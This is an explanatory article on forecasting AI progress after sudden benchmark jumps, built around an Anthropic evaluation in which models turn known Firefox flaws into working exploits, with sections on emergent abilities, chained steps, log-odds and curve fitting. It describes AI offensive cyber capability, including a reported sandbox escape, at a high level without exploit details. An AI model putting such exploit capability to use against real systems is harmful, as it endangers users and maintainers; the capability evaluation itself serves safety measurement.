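# Forecasting AI progress in one domain after a sudden jump in test scores

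## What is a capability jump, and what is there to forecast?

Researchers track AI progress largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that they give to one model after another. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts that a model completes. This rate climbs gradually on many benchmarks, but on some it stays near zero for several models and then passes one half within the next one or two. A rise of that kind is a capability jump. People who have to plan around what AI can do in the benchmark's domain then need a forecast, and they have two or three informative numbers to base it on.

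### The Firefox 147 evaluation

A well-documented case comes from computer security. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find security flaws in Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit them, meaning turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts from different starting points.

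Anthropic then turned the exercise into a standing evaluation, which it described in April 2026 in the system card for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). The tested model receives 50 crash categories, along with the crashes Opus 4.6 found in each, and makes five attempts per category, for 250 trials in total. It has to judge which flaws are worth pursuing. To succeed, it must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary web page code cannot do. A full success scores 1.0 and partial control of the program scores 0.5. The rates below count only full successes.

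Opus 4.6 scored 0.8% and Mythos Preview 72.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the charts in Anthropic's card. The Mythos Preview figure agrees with the count of 181 working exploits that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave on the day the model was announced. Anthropic has since published results on the same test for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in its May 2026 card, for Mythos 5 in its June card, and for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its September card.

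| Model | Full successes in 250 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 181 (177 in a later run) | 72.4% (70.8%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

The rows are in order of release. The rates rise and fall because Anthropic develops Opus and Mythos as separate lines, and Mythos is the more capable one. Forecasters usually care about the frontier, which is the best result so far. On this test, the frontier rose from 0.8% to 72.4%, then to 88.4%, and then to 98.0%.

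Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, and other defences. The model attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test shell, so a success in the evaluation is well short of a break-in on a real user's machine. Carlini and colleagues report a separate case in which Mythos Preview also escaped a browser's sandbox, but the 72.4% does not measure how often it could do that.

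The result is also limited in breadth. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash category the model had started from. When it repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs, Mythos Preview's full-success rate fell to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6 had essentially no full successes. By the usual definition, there is a jump only on the original version of the test. The gain in ability was still real, because Opus 4.6 had access to the same two bugs in that version and almost never managed to use them. But the 250 trials are closer to many repetitions of a few tasks than to 250 separate problems, so a forecaster who treats the 72.4% as a broad average over browser flaws will expect too much of the model elsewhere.

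### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

A success rate measures ability poorly near its lowest and highest values. Near zero, the floor, a model can improve a good deal without its score changing much. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice on the Firefox test and Opus 4.7 three times, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. A benchmark is saturated when scores have gathered near the highest attainable score, the ceiling, and no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. This happened with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic dropped the benchmark from its next cards.

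A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100% because some tasks may be faulty or lack information needed to solve them. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and by September Anthropic had retired the test as saturated.

To compare changes at different heights, analysts often convert a success rate p into log-odds:

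ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds of success, so a rate of 90% means odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm makes the scale symmetric around 50%.

| Success rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.6 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

A simple model of test-taking justifies this scale. Suppose a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability a minus the task's difficulty d, and follows the S-shaped curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−d)). Then the log-odds equal a − d exactly, so steady growth in ability appears as a straight line. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the relation is only approximate, but it still corrects the worst distortion of the percentage scale. In log-odds, a rise from 1% to 10% is the same size as a rise from 90% to 99%, and larger than a rise from 40%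 to 60%.

On the Firefox test, the three frontier steps are 71.6, 16.0 and 9.6 percentage points, so progress appears to be running out. Converted to log-odds, the steps are about 5.8, 1.1 and 1.9. The first is still by far the largest, but the third is larger than the second.

That comparison needs care, because log-odds also magnify noise near 0% and 100%. Mythos 5.1 failed five trials, which gives a value of 3.9. Three failures would have given 4.4, and seven would have given 3.5. A change of two trials in Mythos Preview's result would have moved its value by only 0.04. The size of the initial jump is uncertain for the same reason. Its starting point is based on two successes, so if the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the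 count, so that zero successes in 250 trials gives about −6.2.

### Why there are so few points

Forecasters of AI ability in one domain rarely have the long series of comparable measurements that weather and economic forecasters have, partly because developers release frontier models only every few months. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, then announced Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even with unusually fast releases that year, a forecaster would have only four data points from them.

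The tests are also new, and models soon score close to the maximum. Nobody could have run the Firefox evaluation in 2025, because it consists of crashes that a 2026 model discovered in a 2026 browser. Five months after its introduction, the best model scored 98.0%. Developers respond by changing the set of tests. Anthropic dropped Cybench from the May card and added two harder evaluations, ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. In July, it added CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym for Opus 5. CyberGym was gone by September. Each replacement makes it possible to tell models apart again, but has no earlier scores to compare with.

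Test conditions may change within a series of scores. In April, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz with roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. By May it was using a harder subset of about 830, so the counts from the two months are not directly comparable. Safeguards matter even more. Opus 4.8 scored 0% on the Firefox test with its misuse filters on and 8.8% with them off.

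Sometimes test conditions change by accident. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the tested model has to make a small language model train faster, and the score is the speedup it achieves. In June 2026 the company discovered that earlier runs had used different types of processor, and it repeated them on a single type. Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times, while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 30. The newer model's score therefore went from 1.4 times the older model's to twice it, though neither model had changed. Small differences between scores may be due to chance. The gap between Mythos Preview's two Firefox results, 72.4% and 70.8%, is well within what chance would produce in 250 trials.

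### Four different forecasts

"What comes next?" can mean several things after a jump, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to another.

The narrowest target is the next score on the same test. This forecast is easy to check, and the test's 100% ceiling limits the range of possible scores. After Mythos Preview's 72.4%, the next frontier result could add at most 27.6 points, and a guess in the eighties would have been close to Mythos 5's 88.4%. After a score of 98.0%, the next result can add at most 2 points, so it is hardly worth forecasting.

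A forecast of when scores will cross a threshold also depends on when models are released. If someone had asked in April 2026 when an Anthropic model would first reach 90%, the answer would have been September, when Anthropic published the results of Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 fell only four trials short in June, so a little luck in one run would have made the date almost three months earlier. The date also depends on which models count. Anthropic's models first passed 50% in April if Mythos is included, and in July if the question is about the Opus line. Some thresholds that matter for policy are not defined by a score, so forecasting when a model will cross them partly means forecasting somebody's judgement. Under Anthropic's framework, a model enters a higher risk tier once it can conduct cyber operations completely autonomously and with novel offensive methods. In September, the company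 judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that tier but was getting closer.

The Firefox score is a weak guide to performance on harder tasks in the same domain. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.0% on the Firefox test, but it produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs (54%) on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and leaves several defences switched on. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model must find its own flaw in fully patched software, it earned the top grade on 17 targets out of about 830 starting points (2%).

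A new model can also improve on one security test without improving on others. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 17.6 points on the Firefox test when Anthropic ran both with the same supporting software. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Mythos 5, found the two models similar on its own security tasks. Both could complete a simulated attack on a company network, and neither could when basic protections were added. Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system, while Mythos 5 never did. A forecaster who extrapolated from the Firefox gain would have wrongly expected Mythos 5 to do better on these simulations too.

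People usually want to know about effects outside the test, which the score measures least directly. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, in a month with a record 423 security fixes. Only a few months earlier, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects had known AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop". The Firefox evaluation did not measure this large practical change, because it tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, and Mozilla's gain came from finding new ones. The gain also came from software around the model that builds and runs a test case to check each suspected bug before anyone reads about it.

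Other bottlenecks also hold back the effects of a jump. In April, Carlini and colleagues had thousands of serious vulnerabilities waiting for disclosure, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, partly because professionals check the most severe reports by hand before sending them on. Restricted access is another bottleneck. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It released Mythos 5 to the general public as Claude Fable 5, which passes flagged security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. The rise to 88.4% therefore gave ordinary users almost no new ability in this domain.

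Forecasters use three kinds of methods for these questions. They can fit a trend to scores, on one benchmark or many combined, and extend it. They can measure the time horizon and project its growth. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a given probability. They can also use expert elicitation, which means collecting probabilities in a structured way from specialists or trained forecasters, who can consider facts that test scores don't include, such as release plans and access rules.

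## Why do scores go from near zero to most tasks solved?

A score can jump because ability rose suddenly or because steady gains in ability showed up abruptly in the score. Seven mechanisms can produce a jump, often in combination, and they lead to different forecasts of the next result.

### Chained steps

Many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent and a model completes each with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps, raising p from 80% to 98% lifts the success rate from about 1% to 67%.

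| Success per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | about 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | about 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% halves the errors, but it raises the success rate on the 20-step task by only 15 points. On the 100-step task, the same improvement nearly triples the success rate. After a jump of this kind, a forecaster should therefore expect smaller gains on the test that jumped and larger ones on longer tests where scores are still low.

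In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s, which is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 80% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 3 steps. At 98%, that rises to about 34 steps, and at 99% to about 69. Task length can grow quickly even as gains in accuracy per step shrink. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to human working time. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 70% becomes 49%.

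Real models violate the assumption that every step has the same, independent chance of success. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without reasoning first. Planting errors in the conversation history caused the models to make more new errors. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Removing it can therefore improve results on long tasks far more than first-step accuracy would suggest.

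Ord has also given up the assumption of a constant failure rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this, because differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average is about 1.5%, although the risk on each task has stayed the same.

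Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If agents fail through bad luck at one of many steps, they should succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some of this agreement may arise because runs launched together can share a technical fault. But the result suggests that luck at individual steps matters less than the simple formula implies, and that agents consistently succeed or consistently fail at many tasks.

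### Tasks of similar difficulty

If an agent either always solves a task or never does, a benchmark's success rate is the share of tasks within the agent's reach. How fast the rate rises then depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Under the S-shaped curve that justifies using log-odds, the success rate on a set of equally hard tasks goes from 5% to 95% when ability grows by 5.9 units. If the tasks' difficulties are spread evenly over 20 units, the same rise takes 18.9 units, so a steadily improving model needs about three times as long to make it.

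Tasks that seem to vary in difficulty for people can be about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 software tasks and estimated how difficulty for AI depends on the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Scores on a benchmark of 2-to-30-minute tasks would be likely to jump, and its designers might think they had covered a wide range of difficulty.

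In the extreme case, a benchmark repeats the same obstacle across many tasks. In the Firefox evaluation, for example, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The next model will probably solve most of the remaining tasks on such a benchmark, but its score won't help much in predicting when models will solve tasks at the next level of difficulty.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the debate over emergent abilities

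Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, calling them emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

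Another of their examples shows that a flat score can be misleading. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

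Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, they found that small models gave the correct answer a higher and higher probability while their scores stayed close to chance. But they doubted that all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit.

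Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5, but the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%. The arithmetic is the same as for chained steps, but here the jump disappears if researchers score the same answers by counting wrong digits.

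They tested this in several ways:

- **Changing the metric.** When they counted the corrections that GPT-3's answers needed, the jumps on two arithmetic tasks turned into smooth improvement.
- **Adding test questions.** With more questions, even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance on exact answers. A test with 100 questions cannot reliably detect a success rate of 0.1%.
- **Comparing published results.** More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

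The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also be high if BIG-Bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks. Re-scoring the same answers is more convincing. The jump still matters, though, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five. A smooth measure helps forecasters because they can extrapolate it more easily and then convert the result into a success rate.

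Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared each model's scores on 12 datasets with its pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. On the two exam datasets, they also tracked the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer, and the threshold still appeared.

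The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a fair continuous measure. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the outcome, to smooth out LaMDA's jumps. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score also improved before the threshold, but they argued that this need not reflect any progress on the task, because the score also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same complication as one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model picks the right option only if it assigns that option a higher probability than each alternative, so a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

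If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, an early rise above chance is a sign of further progress, because the models in their experiments kept improving after they crossed the threshold. But scores from before the rise would not have shown when it would begin.

### Training runs that split into two clusters

Most of these studies trained one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds at each model size to train models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

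At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will usually get something close to the most common result, and so will see a jump.

They found similar clusters in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset part of it in 80 random ways and trained each version further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 versions scored around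 25% or higher. The two clusters at 10% MMLU data remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot account for them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps inside models. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models.

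Attention patterns determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one, and new patterns appeared at the same time as the sudden improvement. Researchers copied the patterns of 16 attention heads, the components that produce them, into the last version saved before the change. That version gained most of the missing ability, so the patterns were a cause of the improvement.

Frontier developers cannot afford to train a model hundreds of times to check whether a result was luck. If large models behave like these small ones, a jump may partly reflect an unlucky run followed by a lucky one. A larger successor would then probably have the ability too, but a smaller or cheaper model might not.

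These experiments partly support both sides. The success of individual models can change abruptly while the chance of success changes smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs.

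### New or targeted training

A developer can also cause a jump by changing how it trains a model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied developers' use of knowledge about benchmark tasks during training. They distinguish this from cheating, since the developers do not train on the test questions themselves. To adjust for it, the researchers gave every model the same task-specific training before the test. Most cases of emergence then disappeared, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. On MMLU, accuracy then began to rise at a much smaller model size.

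Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, can add an ability that the model did not show before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language based on a puzzle game so that no model could have seen solutions to its problems. On one family of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B never produced a correct program, even with 128 attempts per problem.

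The researchers first rewarded only programs that passed every test. The model never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They then gave partial credit for each test passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 training steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. They succeeded by starting with partial credit and then switching to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it climbed suddenly, and by the end the model could solve every problem in the test set. A developer who tested the model shortly before the climb would have found almost no ability, although most of the training was already complete.

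The new skills transferred only partly to other problems. In further experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle somewhat harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, though less well as complexity grew. They did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. So after targeted training, a forecaster can expect high scores on similar tasks, but not necessarily the same gain across the domain.

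Later progress depends on whether developers can keep extending the method. Targeted training may produce a level shift, a one-time gain after which progress continues at its old rate. A method that developers can scale up over several generations may produce a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Reasoning models may have done this. The first gain can be large in either case. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not carry out even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the version trained to reason, could carry out more than 100. A forecaster who sees only those two results cannot tell a level shift from a slope change.

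### Larger budgets and better agent software

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, an agent may process in one attempt. If they raise the limit when they test a new model, its score may rise mostly because of the higher limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured this effect on their own cybersecurity tasks (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). They gave models released before and during November 2025 much higher token limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and added software that condensed the agent's history so the agent could keep working.

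Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. In cybersecurity, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. AISI has since found the same pattern on public software engineering benchmarks, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. However, it also noted METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue at high budgets on all software tasks.

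Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs cost only about $10 each on average at the 50-million limit, so evaluators who had been using small budgets could afford one large increase, but further increases of the same size soon become costly.

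Better agent software can have a similar effect. It may let a model run its own code, check its results or recover from mistakes, and it often arrives with a new model. AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the software's contribution from the model's. A forecaster should check whether the older model ran with the same software and budget before attributing a jump to the newer model.

### Wide gaps between measured models

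Steady progress also looks abrupt if nobody tests the models in between. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by one every two months, starting from a success rate of 1%. Tests every two months would show success rates of 1%, 3%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see a jump from 1% to 60%.

The early evidence for emergence had gaps of this kind. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query in 2023, the largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest 6.7 billion, a 26-fold difference. They gave the small number of large models as one reason steady progress can look sudden. In the Firefox evaluation, the scores of later Opus models filled in much of the range that the frontier had crossed in one step.

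If a gap between the two models fully explains the jump, the jump isn't evidence that the pace of progress has changed. The forecaster should spread the gain in log-odds over the time or training compute between the models and extrapolate at that rate. Time and compute can give different forecasts. If a developer releases an unusually large model early, the jump may include progress that would otherwise have come over several releases, and the next model may add less than the calendar trend suggests.

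### Telling the mechanisms apart

A sudden jump in scores often has more than one cause. For example, new training may make a model more likely to succeed at each step, and the score then rises much more because each task requires a chain of successful steps. The most useful checks change only one condition at a time, such as the scoring rule or the token budget.

| Mechanism | What to expect after the jump | Observation that would identify it |
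|---|---|---|
| Chained steps | Smaller gains on the same test, larger gains on longer tasks | Success falls steadily as evaluators lengthen the same task, and repeated runs fail at different steps |
| Tasks of similar difficulty | A quick approach to the ceiling, with little information about harder tasks | Models start to solve most of the tasks at about the same time, while a harder set stays near zero |
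| All-or-nothing scoring | Continued steady progress on a partial-credit measure | The jump disappears when evaluators give partial credit to the same answers |
| Luck in training runs | Larger successors probably have the ability too, smaller or cheaper models may not | Repeated training runs of the same model split into successes and failures |
| New or targeted training | High scores on similar tasks, then either the old rate of progress or a faster one | An older model makes a similar gain after the same training |
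| Larger budget or better software | Further gains that cost more and more, unless models or software improve | The older model closes much of the gap under the new test conditions |
| Gaps between measured models | Growth at the earlier rate in log-odds | Models of intermediate size or date have intermediate scores |

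## What can a curve through two or three points tell?

A curve with two adjustable numbers, or parameters, can pass exactly through two points whatever its shape, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the shape is right. Testing the shape requires at least one more point than the curve has parameters. Soon after a jump, that extra point is usually the result the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Three candidate curves

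| Curve | Formula for success rate p at time t | Parameters | Points needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage | p = a + bt | 2 (level a, rate b) | 3 |
| Straight line in log-odds | ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt | 2 (level a, rate b) | 3 |
| Logistic with a free ceiling | p = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt)) | 3 (level a, rate b, ceiling L) | 4 |

A straight line in percentage has no floor or ceiling, so it soon leaves the range of possible scores. A straight line in log-odds stays between 0% and 100% and looks like an S on the percentage scale. The third curve is the same S, except that its ceiling can be below 100%. That is realistic for benchmarks with faulty tasks, but fitting the ceiling requires another data point.

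In April 2026 the frontier on the Firefox test, in which models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, had two points, 0.8% and 72.4%. Repeating that gain of 71.6 percentage points would have put the next model at an impossible 144%. In log-odds, the two points are −4.82 and 0.96, a step of 5.78. Repeating that step would have given 6.75, or 99.9%, which is less than one failure in 250 trials. Mythos 5 failed 29 of 250 trials and scored 88.4%, or 2.03 in log-odds, so the second step was 1.07.

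The gaps between releases also matter, because a longer gap leaves more time for progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and published the cards for the three Mythos models on April 7, June 9 and September 1, so the gaps are 61, 63 and 84 days. The first two are so similar that adjusting for them barely changes the comparison, but the last is a third longer than the one before it. The last step, from 88.4% to 98.0%, is 1.7 times as large as the previous step in log-odds, but progress per day was only 1.3 times as fast.

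| Step on the frontier | Days | Change in log-odds | Change per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 61 | 5.78 | 2.85 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 63 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 84 | 1.86 | 0.66 |

A forecaster in June had three points and could choose between several ways of extending them to September 1:

| Method | Forecast for September 1 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage through the last two points | 109.7% |
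| Straight line in log-odds through the last two points | 96.9% |
| Best-fitting straight line in log-odds through all three points | 99.94% |
| Logistic with a free ceiling through all three points | 88.4% |
| Actual result | 98.0% |

Leaving out the point from before the jump gave the best forecast. The line through the last two points predicted about eight failures in 250 trials, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports five. The line through all three points was steeper because it included the jump, and it predicted less than one failure. This is weak evidence for the method, though, because it is only one forecast, and any forecast between 88.4% and 100% would have missed by less than 10 percentage points.

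### How uncertain the steps are

The forecasts above treat each score as exact, which is a poor assumption for the score before the jump. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's true success rate is 0.1% to 2.9%, or −6.9 to −3.5 in log-odds, so the jump to Mythos Preview was somewhere between about 4.5 and 7.9. The larger figure is almost twice the smaller, and the difference is due only to chance in a handful of trials.

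Later steps are more certain in absolute terms. The 95% interval for the step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 runs from 0.6 to 1.5, and the interval for the next step runs from 0.9 to 2.8. The two intervals overlap so much that the apparent speed-up between June and September may be luck.

All of these intervals assume independent trials. The Firefox test makes five attempts from each of 50 starting points, and attempts from the same starting point may succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

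1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 250 trials carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The range for Opus 4.6's true rate then widens to roughly 0.004–6%, and the range for the jump widens to about 3.7–11 log-odds.

Even this correction is probably too small. Trials from different starting points mostly ended up at the same two bugs, so they weren't independent across groups either. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs to take control of the program, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. An increase from one bug to four is far too small a sample for a precise growth rate.

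More trials would reduce the noise in each model's score, but they would not add points to the curve. If Anthropic ran each of the four models 10,000 times on the same crashes, the forecaster would know their scores very precisely but would still have only three steps between them.

### Which models belong on the curve

A forecaster could plot series other than the frontier. Anthropic's successive Opus models scored 0.8%, 1.2%, 8.8% and 52.4%. The steps between these scores in log-odds are 0.4, 2.1 and 2.4, so progress in that series seems to speed up, while the frontier slowed sharply after its first step. Both series start with the same model and use the same test.

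A third series shows no progress in full exploits. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a smaller model, on June 30, neither it nor its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, had produced one in 250 trials. With the usual correction for zero successes, both models are at −6.2 in log-odds, so a line through them is flat and forecasts no improvement. Yet three weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a score of 88.4% for Mythos 5. Because both Sonnet models scored zero, a line through their scores can't measure any progress between them.

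A forecaster who wants to know when attackers could first have a capability should follow the scores of frontier models. One who wants to know what a cheaper or more widely available model can do should follow that line of models, and can use the frontier scores as evidence that a higher score is possible. Mixing the lines creates false changes in capability, such as the fall from 72.4% to 1.2% between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

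### Level shift or slope change?

After a jump, a forecaster wants to know whether progress will return to its old rate (a level shift) or continue at a faster one (a slope change). Let y be the log-odds of success and T the time of the jump:

- Before the jump: y = a + bt
- After the jump: y = a + bt + D + c(t − T)

D is the size of the level shift and c is the change in slope. If c is zero, progress has returned to its old rate, b. If D is zero, the whole rise came from faster growth.

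Suppose the forecaster somehow knows a, b and T. The first point after the jump, y₁ at time t₁, then gives one equation:

D + c(t₁ − T) = y₁ − a − bt₁

The left side has two unknowns, D and c, so infinitely many combinations of them fit perfectly. Measuring y₁ more accurately doesn't help, because it makes only the right side more precise.

Different combinations of level shift and slope change lead to very different forecasts. The forecasts here assume that the old rate on the Firefox test was 0.5 log-odds per 30 days and that any faster growth began with the release of Opus 4.6. By April 7, the old rate would have added about 1.0 log-odds, leaving 4.8 of the jump unexplained. The forecast for June 9 is 88% if all of that was a level shift, 98.9% if it was split evenly, and 99.9% if all of it was a slope change.

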